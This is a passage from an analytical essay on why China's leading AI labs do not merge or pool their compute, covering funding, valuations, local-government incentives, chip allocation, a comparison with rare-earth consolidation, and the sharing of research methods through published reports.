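Many of the labs are a short taxi ride from each other in Beijing, and researchers told Lambert that moving between them is normal. He concluded that the labs respect each other and feel "far more like an ecosystem than battling tribes". A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs commented under his article that "tribalism between Chinese labs is real". The reader thought it was probably less dramatic than in some American labs, and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor.

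The reply is anonymous and nobody can check it, but an employee sees more of the daily rivalry than Lambert could by touring six organisations in 36 hours. Lambert himself found that all the labs feared ByteDance.

Competition for staff also affects how the companies raise money. According to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a venture capital investor told Caixin magazine that DeepSeek had sought outside funding partly to offer its employees shares, because competitors were going public. Researchers who own shares lose money if their employer gives away its lead.

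Staff rivalry explains secrecy about research better than it explains separate chips. Two labs could take turns on a cluster without their researchers meeting. People who change jobs also take methods with them, and many leaders already know each other. WireScreen found that 16 of 52 prominent people in Chinese AI had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research lab in Beijing.

### Investors pay for separate successes

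Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. They raised $558 million and $619 million, according to China AI Map, an unofficial online tracker. When they listed, both were losing more than $10 for every $1 of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million yuan, or about 2.2 yuan for each yuan of sales. MiniMax lost $358 million on revenue of $116.6 million, or about $3.10 for each dollar of sales. These ratios were a large improvement, but the money each firm raised by listing would cover only about a year of losses at the first-half rate.

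Both companies soon sought more money from investors. In July, Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu wanted to raise another HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion). MiniMax completed a HK$16 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds the same month. Zhipu raised about $5 billion in September, mainly for compute and its next models, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on the German stock site AktienCheck.

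Moonshot stayed private and raised money even faster. Annualised revenue in the table is roughly what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales.

| Moonshot's funding rounds | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | Not public |
| Early 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion | Not public |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 million (April) |
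| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | $300 million (June) |
| Closed by October 2026 | Not public | About $50 billion | $1 billion (August) |

The figures for the first round come from The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*, and those for the next two from iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. In July, Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion, but investors offered far more after its Kimi K3 model came out, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially in September to list in Hong Kong. The listing could come in early 2027 and raise up to $5 billion.

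These prices are based on expectations of enormous growth. In August, Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of slightly more than $2 billion. Their combined valuation was $188 billion, roughly 90 times that revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion in annualised revenue. According to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*, private share trading valued them at about $2.3 trillion in October. That is at most 23 times their revenue.

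Investors who pay 90 times a company's revenue are betting that this company in particular will win. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that both companies were eager for investors to see them as foundation model makers first, even though MiniMax had popular apps to sell. They could hardly present themselves that way if they shared a base model with four competitors. Investors also reward small differences between models. At the start of September, Zhipu was worth 4.6 times as much as MiniMax with 1.2 times the revenue, and Huxiu attributed the difference to the quality of Zhipu's models.

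Much of this money may not be purely commercial, but state money can keep separate firms going too. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* traces part of the funding rush to government venture funds. WireScreen followed Moonshot's shareholders back through layers of funds and found 18 government bodies that together owned 18.1% of its Beijing company, although none appears on its share register. The largest holder is the national pension fund, at 7.4%. These holdings are indirect and scattered, so they give no single official the power to merge Moonshot with another firm. Rhodium Group expects that even if state investment became more aggressive, it would still go mainly to chips, not frontier labs.

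### Alibaba and Tencent as rivals, landlords and shareholders

Alibaba and Tencent train their own models, rent out compute and invest in their competitors. By 6 August 2026, according to WireScreen, Tencent had invested in all five leading start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun) and Alibaba in three. On a smaller scale, Meituan also trains its own model, LongCat, and invests in competitors. It bought into Zhipu before Zhipu's listing and led Moonshot's May funding round through its venture fund.

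MiniMax's ties to Alibaba are the best documented because MiniMax is a listed company. In December 2025 Alibaba held 13.66% of MiniMax's shares but only 3.64% of the votes, and an Alibaba executive sat on the board without a management role, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (2026) reported that Alibaba also backed the listing. MiniMax's share sale in July diluted Alibaba's stake, which was 12.6% in August and still the largest held by an outsider. Tencent owned 2.6% before the listing, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, and still holds shares, though WireScreen gives no current percentage.

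MiniMax's spending with Alibaba Cloud also grew, from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. Because Alibaba is a large shareholder, Hong Kong's listing rules require MiniMax to set yearly limits on their dealings. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* raised those limits in August 2026. The new limits are $300 million for 2026, $400 million for 2027 and $500 million for 2028, more than three times the old total, according to TechNode. If an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, $300 million would pay for about 17,000 of them all year.

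Alibaba's exact stake in Moonshot is not public. Reports range from about 15% to 36%, and WireScreen gives no figure because neither company has confirmed one. Foreign investors and Chinese technology companies often hold shares in start-ups through a parent company in the Cayman Islands, and Chinese records don't cover those shares. Moonshot is closing its Cayman company and moving the investors' stakes into its main Chinese company, because Beijing wants firms to give up these offshore structures before they list. Its listing documents should therefore give the first official figure.

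These arrangements pool some hardware. Two labs that rent from Alibaba Cloud can use the same chips at different times, which cuts idle time without the labs having to cooperate. Alibaba can also move chips to whichever customer needs them, and it gains a little from MiniMax's success as well as its own.

But Alibaba doesn't plan its customers' training, so this falls well short of a full pool. MiniMax and the Qwen team each choose their own model designs and run their own experiments, so any duplicated research continues. Alibaba has too few votes at MiniMax to change that, and the founder of Moonshot holds a majority of its Beijing company. Moonshot also rents from several providers. The cloud companies have a conflict of interest too, because in a shortage they may favour their own products over their customers, as Tencent did in 2025.

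### A pool of two labs

Two labs might fail to pool their compute even if both would benefit. Economists call this a collective-action problem, where everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by holding back. An example with invented numbers shows how it could happen.

Suppose two equal labs can each build a model that scores 40 on some test. If both pool all their chips and findings, their joint model scores 46. If one lab joins but keeps its newest methods and best chips for private work, it still benefits from the other's full contribution and reaches 45, while the other reaches only 41.

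Customers and investors pay for a lead as well as for quality. Suppose a lab's payoff is its own score plus its lead over the other lab in points, or minus its deficit if it trails. A lab that holds back while the other contributes gets 45 + 4 = 49, and the other gets 41 − 4 = 37. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B contributes fully | B holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
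| **A contributes fully** | 46, 46 | 37, 49 |
| **A holds back** | 49, 37 | 40, 40 |

If B contributes, A gets 49 by holding back and 46 by contributing. If B holds back, A gets 40 by holding back and 37 by contributing. Holding back is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore hold back and get 40 each, although they would get 46 each if both contributed.

Labs hold back because being ahead is valuable. If a lead were worth nothing, contributing would always give a lab one point more than holding back, and the pool would work. With these scores, the pool fails once each point of lead is worth more than a quarter of a point of quality. The large gap between Zhipu's and MiniMax's valuations suggests that investors value a lead highly.

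The table treats the choice as a single event, but labs release models year after year. Suppose a lab that held back lost its place in the pool for good. It would gain 3 points once (49 instead of 46) and lose 6 points in every later round (40 instead of 46). Contributing would then be the better choice as long as the lab valued each round at more than a third of the one before. This is a serious objection to the single-round version, but the threat of exclusion only works if labs can tell when another is holding back, and a lab can hide a successful experiment much more easily than a missing shipment of chips.

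A ban on rented chips would change little if it hurt both labs equally, since taking five points off every score leaves the advantage of holding back at three points. But the November 2026 rule hurts Moonshot far more than Alibaba. Suppose lab A rents its chips and lab B owns chips, and the ban cuts A's solo score to 34 and the joint model's to 44, while B could still reach 40 alone. If they worked separately, A would get 34 − 6 = 28 and B would get 40 + 6 = 46. In an honest pool both would get 44, so A would gain 16 points and B would lose 2. The ban therefore makes A keen to pool but gives B a reason to refuse. It would push both towards a pool only if neither could still train a competitive flagship alone.

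**A side payment** could solve the problem of unequal labs. In the example of the ban, A could pay B any amount between 2 and 16 points and leave both better off than on their own. The payment could be cash or shares, though a start-up that pays a giant in shares may become its subsidiary. Each lab would still be tempted to hold back after joining, so the contract would also need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than 3 points.

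Shareholdings like Alibaba's can work as a partial side payment. If B owns a share *s* of A and adds that share of A's payoff to its own, it gets 49 + 37*s* in the original table by holding back and 46 + 46*s* by contributing. Contributing is better only when *s* is above one third. Alibaba's 12.6% stake in MiniMax is well below that threshold. The highest reported figure for its Moonshot stake, 36%, is slightly above it, but the exact threshold depends on the table's invented scores. Moonshot would still hold back, because Alibaba's stake changes only Alibaba's incentives.

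A funding collapse could end this separation fastest, because a lab that can't pay for its next training run has little left to protect. This is a realistic danger. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$379.20 on 1 December 2026, down from a peak of HK$2,980, and fell almost 6% the next day. In January 2027, early investors and insiders at Zhipu and MiniMax will be free to sell large blocks of shares. When a smaller restriction on sales ended in July, MiniMax's shares fell 18% in a day. Moonshot's listing could also slip if markets stay unstable.

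But start-ups that fell behind have so far dropped out instead of forming a pool. 01.AI's core team, for example, moved to Alibaba, according to China AI Map. A wider collapse would probably send more people and chips to the big internet companies, which also have less money to spare than before. Rhodium Group calculates that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba planned to raise HK$80 billion for AI by selling new shares, its first such sale since listing in Hong Kong.

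## Why the government has not merged the labs

The companies' reasons for staying separate would matter little if Beijing ordered them to merge. Many people outside China expect it to do so eventually, because a one-party state that wants to lead in AI and is short of chips seems likely to pool its chips in one project. China has done something similar before, when it brought its leading physicists together in a secret state programme that tested the country's first atomic bomb in 1964.

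The expectation that the government would merge the labs depends on three premises: that the Party can make private companies obey, that its leaders want the most capable model above everything else AI offers, and that they think one project would build it sooner than several. The evidence for the Party's power is strong. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that in late April the NDRC, the economic planning agency, told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American investment without its approval. The evidence for the other two premises is much weaker.

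### What Beijing wants from AI

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through science, industry and government. It aims for 70% integration of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the American Affairs essay *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so a Chinese lab could build the world's best model without bringing the country closer to meeting them if most factories and offices didn't use it.

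The economic goals have the same emphasis. According to *Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American research institute RAND, Beijing wants the AI industry to reach $100 billion by 2030 and to add over $1 trillion in value elsewhere in the economy. Chinese planners therefore expect at least ten times as much value from using AI as from selling it.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, sets policy until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, by Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. Much of the new material is about applying AI in industry. The plan also promises companies a larger role in research. Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes that it gives leading companies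 "greater autonomy" to choose technical methods in state-funded projects. Merging the labs would take that choice away from most of them. Murphy also considers the plan aspirational and short on specifics, so the promise of autonomy isn't a firm commitment.

If Beijing mainly wants people to use AI, several labs may suit it better than one. Competing labs cut prices to win customers, as DeepSeek did in 2024, while a merged lab would have no Chinese rival to undercut. The government also does not need to own the labs to control what chatbots tell the public, because its regulations already cover every company's models.

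But a merged lab could spread AI too. The state could build one model, publish its weights and let thousands of companies adapt it. A more capable model can also do more kinds of work, which makes people more likely to use it. The emphasis on wide use explains why Beijing is less anxious than American labs about leading the frontier, but it isn't a strong reason to refuse a merger.

Government indecision is probably a better explanation. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people, by building larger language models. Other Chinese researchers think AI has to learn from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. A third and perhaps more influential group compares AI to electricity and expects most of the benefits to go to those who find good uses for it. American Affairs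 concludes that the central government hasn't chosen between these views and supports work on all of them. A single project would have to choose one approach and take chips away from the others.

The Five-Year Plan fits this account. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, notes that it includes "ultra-large" computing clusters and an aim to "explore" AGI, along with robots, AI agents and cheaper compute for small firms. However, public plans are limited evidence, because a government preparing a secret project would be unlikely to announce it.

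### Why each city wants its own lab

Local governments carry out much of China's AI policy, and they compete with each other. According to American Affairs, officials win promotion by producing visible results before their posting ends in the industries Beijing favours. Superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues.

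A leading AI lab helps with the first three, but mostly where it is based. Suppose Moonshot, in Beijing, took over MiniMax, in Shanghai. China would have the same researchers and chips as before, but Shanghai would lose a well-known company, some of the tax revenue it brings in and probably many of the jobs it provides. Shanghai's officials would have little reason to support the deal, and officials in any other city with a lab would feel the same about losing theirs.

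Cities also pay to attract AI companies. One method is the compute voucher, with which a local government repays part of what a company spends on renting chips. The NDRC first encouraged vouchers nationally in December 2023, and they typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost. American Affairs gives these rates for the four cities where the seven leading developers are based:

| City | Leading developers | Share of compute costs repaid |
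| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu | 40% for Chinese-made compute, 30% for foreign |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Up to 60% |
| Shanghai | MiniMax | 80% of training fees |
| Shenzhen | Tencent | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups |

Caps make the vouchers less generous than these percentages suggest. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, although Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou rents 500 H100 chips for three months at $2 an hour each, for a total of $2.19 million. A 60% refund would be $1.31 million, but the cap limits it to $1.1 million, or half the bill. An ordinary $200,000 voucher would cover only 9%.

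Beijing refunds 30% of the cost of renting foreign chips and 40% for Chinese chips, which helps Chinese chipmakers. A company that rents foreign chips for $2 an hour pays $1.40 after the refund. Chinese chips that do the same work also cost $1.40 after the refund if their list price is $2.33 an hour, so they can be 17% more expensive and still compete.

Beijing's city government reported spending over 700 million yuan (about $100 million) on compute subsidies for nearly 100 companies between 2023 and January 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Beijing targets computing capacity of 200,000 PFLOPs by 2027* (2026). That is about 7 million yuan per company. The subsidies cut the companies' compute costs by more than 15%. If the true average is close to 15%, it is well below the official refund rates, likely because of caps.

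Vouchers matter much more to small developers than to the leading labs. Even Hangzhou's largest voucher would cover only 0.4% of the $300 million that MiniMax may spend with Alibaba Cloud in 2026. Cities have other ways to support a leading lab. Hangzhou is setting up a $13 billion state fund for AI, and Graylin and colleagues report that many consider access to city and provincial leaders the most valuable help. Local and central governments also want shares in start-ups, but companies that plan to do business abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers and regulators.

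The central government can overrule cities, so local rivalry can't fully explain why the labs are still separate. But some city leaders also take part in central decisions. Chen Jining, the Shanghai Party secretary whom the authorities placed under investigation in November 2026, belongs to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. City leaders probably make a merger harder to agree on, though there is no public record of one blocking a proposal.

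### Campaigns against ruinous competition

Chinese officials call ruinous competition "involution", meaning that rivals spend ever more effort without any getting ahead. They have used the term for price wars in solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. Graylin and colleagues heard the same word from robotics companies in Shanghai, which expect their industry to consolidate within one to two years.

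Xi Jinping has criticised the rush into AI more than once. In July 2025 he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. On a visit to Ulanqab, the computing hub in Inner Mongolia, on 16 October 2026, he warned against blind competition and development that ignores local conditions. According to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, returned to his remarks a month later. It reported that some local governments had bought chips without checking what customers needed, and that companies they backed had filled computing centres with chips too weak for the newest models while advanced compute was still scarce.

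So far the campaign has targeted wasteful local projects, though it could be a first step towards merging the labs. Xi complained about provinces that copy each other, and *Study Times* warned about data centres that can't repay their costs. Local governments still had 6.5 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2025. The newspaper also argued that markets should decide who gets resources, which is hard to reconcile with a state-run merger. Even if Beijing stopped every poor province from building an AI centre, there could still be seven leading developers in four rich cities.

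### What the national computing network pools

The state does pool some compute through the National Integrated Computing Network, which grew out of a 2022 NDRC programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. The programme sends computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap power and land. Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

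The network has eight national hubs and ten data centre clusters, and more than 70 fast data links connect the main hubs and regions. More than 200 providers sell compute and other services to over 10,000 companies through its online marketplace, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, described three stages of the work in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026):

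1. Operators list the country's computing resources in one database that updates in real time. Gao said in July 2026 that it held about 70% of them.
2. Over the next five years, the network starts to assign computing tasks among selected participants, at first within one company or between companies that cooperate.
3. Tasks move freely between providers, and users don't need to know where their work runs. Gao thinks this could take one or two decades.

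Most of this compute is therefore listed, but the network can schedule little of it so far. At the end of 2025 it could schedule 110,000 petaflops, or 7% of the country's 1.59 million, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If these figures count 16-bit operations, 110,000 petaflops equals about 110,000 H100e, roughly what a typical leading Chinese lab is estimated to have. But if that compute were split evenly among the 1,129 facilities the network monitors, each would have fewer than 100 H100e, far too few to pre-train a flagship model.

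The government's main aim for the network is to put idle machines to work. Server racks were 71.4% occupied nationwide at the end of June 2026, according to The Korea Times. That figure overstates how much work the machines do. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai computing company, argued in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that operators should separately measure how many chips are installed, rented and doing useful work. If, hypothetically, customers rented 80% of the machines in the occupied racks and used them half the time, only 29% of capacity would be doing useful work.

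Zheng thinks China has both a surplus and a shortage of compute. Training needs large clusters, while inference can run on small groups of chips. Chips that are fully booked at peak hours stand idle at night, and places with cheap power have few customers. A network can help with the last two problems by sending work to wherever chips are free, but it can't turn many small sites into one large cluster.

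China's computing network spreads access among many users partly because it is meant to serve smaller companies, whose compute costs the Five-Year Plan aims to lower. The state also doesn't pay for most of the chips. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan (about $589 billion) of investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Companies would have much less reason to invest if they expected the government to give their chips to one national lab.

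The state's record also raises doubts about how well it would run such a lab. RAND calls Beijing's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient and wasteful. It credits private companies with most of the industry's growth, but still expects state support to help Chinese AI overall. Its study gives few details and predates the network's recent expansion. The cases in *Study Times* are more specific, but they involve local companies that bought the wrong chips, and a central project might choose better. Beijing could even use this waste as an argument for taking control, and the first-stage database would show where most of the chips are.

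### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek looks like the obvious choice for a national champion, and the state has owned part of it since 2026, but state money made up little of its first outside funding round. The round closed in June and raised about $7.4 billion, of which the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund put in about $150 million, or 2%, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion. In May, Lazarus had reported that a different state fund, the government's main chip investment fund, was leading the round.

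The state fund did get special terms. It was the only outside investor to invest directly and keep voting rights. The others had to join a partnership that Liang manages and can't sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

In the autumn DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan (almost $16 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. More than a fifth came from state investors, and the 31 new partners included the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Investors in the round bought about 17% of the company (105.5 ÷ 615.5), and a fifth of that is roughly 3.4%, a small stake despite the large investment. Most outside investors again got no votes.

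A merger would therefore still need Liang's consent. Chinese company law requires approval from shareholders with at least two-thirds of the votes, so anyone with more than a third can block a merger. Liang's stake in August was far larger than a third, and he manages the partnership that holds the new investors' shares. Yang Zhilin could block a merger at Moonshot in the same way. Determined pressure from the Party might override these rights, but other founders and investors would notice it.

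State investors have also backed several competing labs at once. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to PitchBook data that Lazarus cites. Moonshot and StepFun each raised about $700 million in early 2026 in rounds that included state money. State-owned China Telecom has invested in DeepSeek while training its own Xing models. If the government had chosen one lab, it would have little reason to let its own companies fund that lab's competitors.

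DeepSeek doesn't depend on the state for money either. It increased the target for its second funding round at least twice, from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors.

### Who may buy Nvidia chips

Beijing has more direct control over imported chips. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials first told companies to stop buying it, then said they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university research. They also considered requiring buyers to buy a set share of Chinese chips as well, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

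By July officials were considering approving fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than half the number Beijing had reportedly approved in late January. Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some of the chips, but each company had to explain how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In September the government signalled that it might also let some companies buy a newer Nvidia chip designed for professional desktop computers, Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

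This is state allocation of compute, but officials have used it mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers. A rough calculation shows what they gave up by dividing the chips. Suppose Beijing allows 200,000 H200s (about 200,000 H100e) and a typical leading lab already has 110,000 H100e. If one lab got all the new chips, it would have 2.8 times its current compute. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, that would be worth almost five months of progress. If four equal labs each got 50,000, each would gain about 1.8 months. Giving everything to one lab would put China's best model about three months further ahead, but the other three labs would get no new chips.

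State media encourage cooperation between chipmakers and AI labs more than cooperation among the labs themselves. In *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) praised the fact that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a new model from the AI company SenseTime by its release day. Engineers have to repeat this work for each lab's model. If seven labs each release one model, ten chipmakers have to make 70 adaptations, while a single shared model would need ten.

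### Why rare earths were easier to merge

Beijing has merged competing companies in other industries, including rare earths, a group of 17 metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic devices. In the 2000s many small mines and refineries, some of them illegal, undercut each other on price and polluted the land around them. The government limited how much each company could produce, and by the mid-2010s it had pushed most of the industry into six large groups. In December 2021 it created China Rare Earth Group by combining the rare earth businesses of two central state-owned companies, Chinalco and China Minmetals, with those of the city of Ganzhou. By 2024 only this group and China Northern Rare Earth received official production quotas.

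China's 2021 rare earth merger was much easier because the state already controlled the companies involved and was mostly moving assets between its own branches. It also put the new group's headquarters in Ganzhou, which gave the city a reason to agree. By contrast, the leading AI developers are mainly private, and foreign investors own large parts of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

Merging rare earth producers let Beijing limit output, enforce its rules and control exports, but its AI Plus policy requires more output at lower prices. A merged AI lab can also lose its researchers, who can join a competitor or move abroad, whereas a refinery keeps running under new owners. Engineers already knew how to separate rare earths, while AI researchers still disagree about which methods will work best.

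Still, consolidating rare earths took more than a decade. Provinces also backed competing solar panel and electric vehicle companies for years before Beijing tried to reduce the duplication. AI may be at an earlier stage. If AI methods stabilize and a few developers pull ahead, a merger would become easier to plan. Chips are also as easy to count as tonnes of ore, and the government already rations the Nvidia chips that companies import.

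### Signs that Beijing had changed its mind

The earliest sign of a move towards merging the labs would probably be a change in who gets scarce chips. If officials gave most new import approvals to one developer, or required buyers to put their chips into a shared cluster, Beijing would be moving towards the national project that *AI 2027* imagined for mid-2026. It would be even stronger evidence if officials reserved one of the Five-Year Plan's ultra-large clusters for a single training run by staff from several labs. The second stage of the computing network, which lets cooperating companies share tasks, could make this possible.

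Changes in control, staffing or policy targets would also suggest that the government was moving toward a merger. The state could demand enough votes to outvote the founders, or order researchers to move from one lab to another. New policy documents might set targets for what Chinese models can do instead of how widely people use them. More state money for DeepSeek would be weaker evidence, since state investors already fund its rivals, as would a failing start-up's sale to Alibaba, which could happen for purely commercial reasons.

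The new American limits on renting chips make a change more likely, because they worsen the chip shortage and increase Beijing's control over supply. The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms is in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Beijing can't easily reassign chips that a foreign company owns in Malaysia. If Chinese developers lose access to overseas chips, they will depend more on chips inside China, where the government can decide who gets them.

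So far the companies have responded separately. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in, while Alibaba plans to spend more on its own T-Head chips. ByteDance is spending more on designing its own chips and still buys from Huawei and Cambricon, according to The Straits Times.

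## How publishing models shares research without sharing chips

Chinese labs don't share their chips, but they publish much of what they learn. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu usually release a model's weights with a long technical report on how they built it. Competitors can use these reports to skip some of their own experiments, so the labs get part of the benefit of pooled research without a contract or a merger.

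Publishing also helps the lab that does it. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Chinese labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. The success of open models then put pressure on companies that had kept theirs closed. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

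A lab also gives up less of its lead by publishing than by sharing a cluster. Competitors usually learn about a method only after the model that uses it is on sale, and then need months to train their own.

### Lambert's argument

Lambert argues that this habit gives Chinese labs a cost advantage. His argument has four premises:

1. Most of the compute for a leading model, about 80% on the estimates he cites, goes to research and not to the final training run.
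2. China's leading labs publish thorough reports on what worked.
3. A lab that reads a competitor's report can spend less on testing the same idea.
4. Closed American labs gain less from the reports, because they are some months ahead.

He concludes that Chinese labs can keep building new models for longer than outsiders expect. The argument depends most on whether reading a report replaces running experiments. Labs cite each other's papers, so readers can trace a method from one lab to the next and see what the second lab still had to do.

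### From DeepSeek to Zhipu

In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier token, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) adds a small component that scores the earlier tokens with little computation and picks the most relevant ones for the full comparison. DeepSeek's version picks 2,048 tokens, less than 2% of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and published working code so that other engineers could see every detail.

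Zhipu used DSA in its GLM-5 model of February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Zhipu first built the model with ordinary attention, warmed up the new component for 1,000 training steps, and then trained the whole model on another 20 billion tokens to adapt it. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for its own conversion. The converted GLM-5 did about as well as the original on four long-text tests, scoring higher on two, the same on one and lower on one. DSA cut the computation needed for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

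Zhipu gained modestly from the smaller conversion. If it had needed as many tokens as DeepSeek, the conversion would have added about 3% to GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens. Zhipu converted the model after nearly all of its pre-training, so most of the savings from more efficient attention must have come later, in post-training and in serving users. Zhipu probably saved the most by not having to do the research that led to DSA, but the cost of that research is not public.

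Zhipu still tested the method against four alternatives, using a 9-billion-parameter model and training each version on 190 billion tokens. All four alternatives made the model worse at finding details in long texts. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, these tests took about 4 × 10^22 operations, almost nine times as many as adapting GLM-5 itself but less than 1% of its pre-training. Checking a published idea can therefore take more compute than adopting it, but still far less than a full training run.

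Zhipu later improved the method. Its GLM-5.2 scores tokens in only some layers and reuses the selection in neighbouring layers, according to *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026).

### From Moonshot to DeepSeek

Ideas have also spread to DeepSeek. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters based on its errors in each batch of training data. Many labs used one called AdamW before Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced another, Muon, in 2024. *Muon* (2025) reports tests in which the new optimiser reached the same prediction error as AdamW with 48% to 52% of the operations.

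Moonshot worked out how to train very large models with the Muon optimizer. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the attention scores, which determine how much one token affects the processing of another, rose above 1,000. Scores that high can ruin a training run, so Moonshot shrank the responsible weights whenever the scores passed a set limit. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

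DeepSeek switched to Muon for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites Moonshot's earlier work on scaling Muon, though DeepSeek did not use Moonshot's fix. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If AdamW needed twice as many operations at that size, Muon saved DeepSeek the same number again. The ratio may not hold for so large a model, but even half that saving would exceed the compute used to train R1.

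Labs can still repeat each other's work. Zhipu found that Muon worked badly with Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek invented. It solved the problem by separately adjusting each attention head, one of many attention calculations that run in parallel. DeepSeek made nearly the same change months later, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits other papers for it. DeepSeek may have reached the idea independently of Zhipu, in which case both labs ran similar experiments.

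### Why the labs don't share one base model

Many Chinese models now have a similar design. They are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Kimi K2 all belong to one main line of designs and differ in details such as how they spread work evenly between experts. Moonshot's own comparison of Kimi K2 with DeepSeek-V3 shows how much it copied and what it changed:

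| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 8 |
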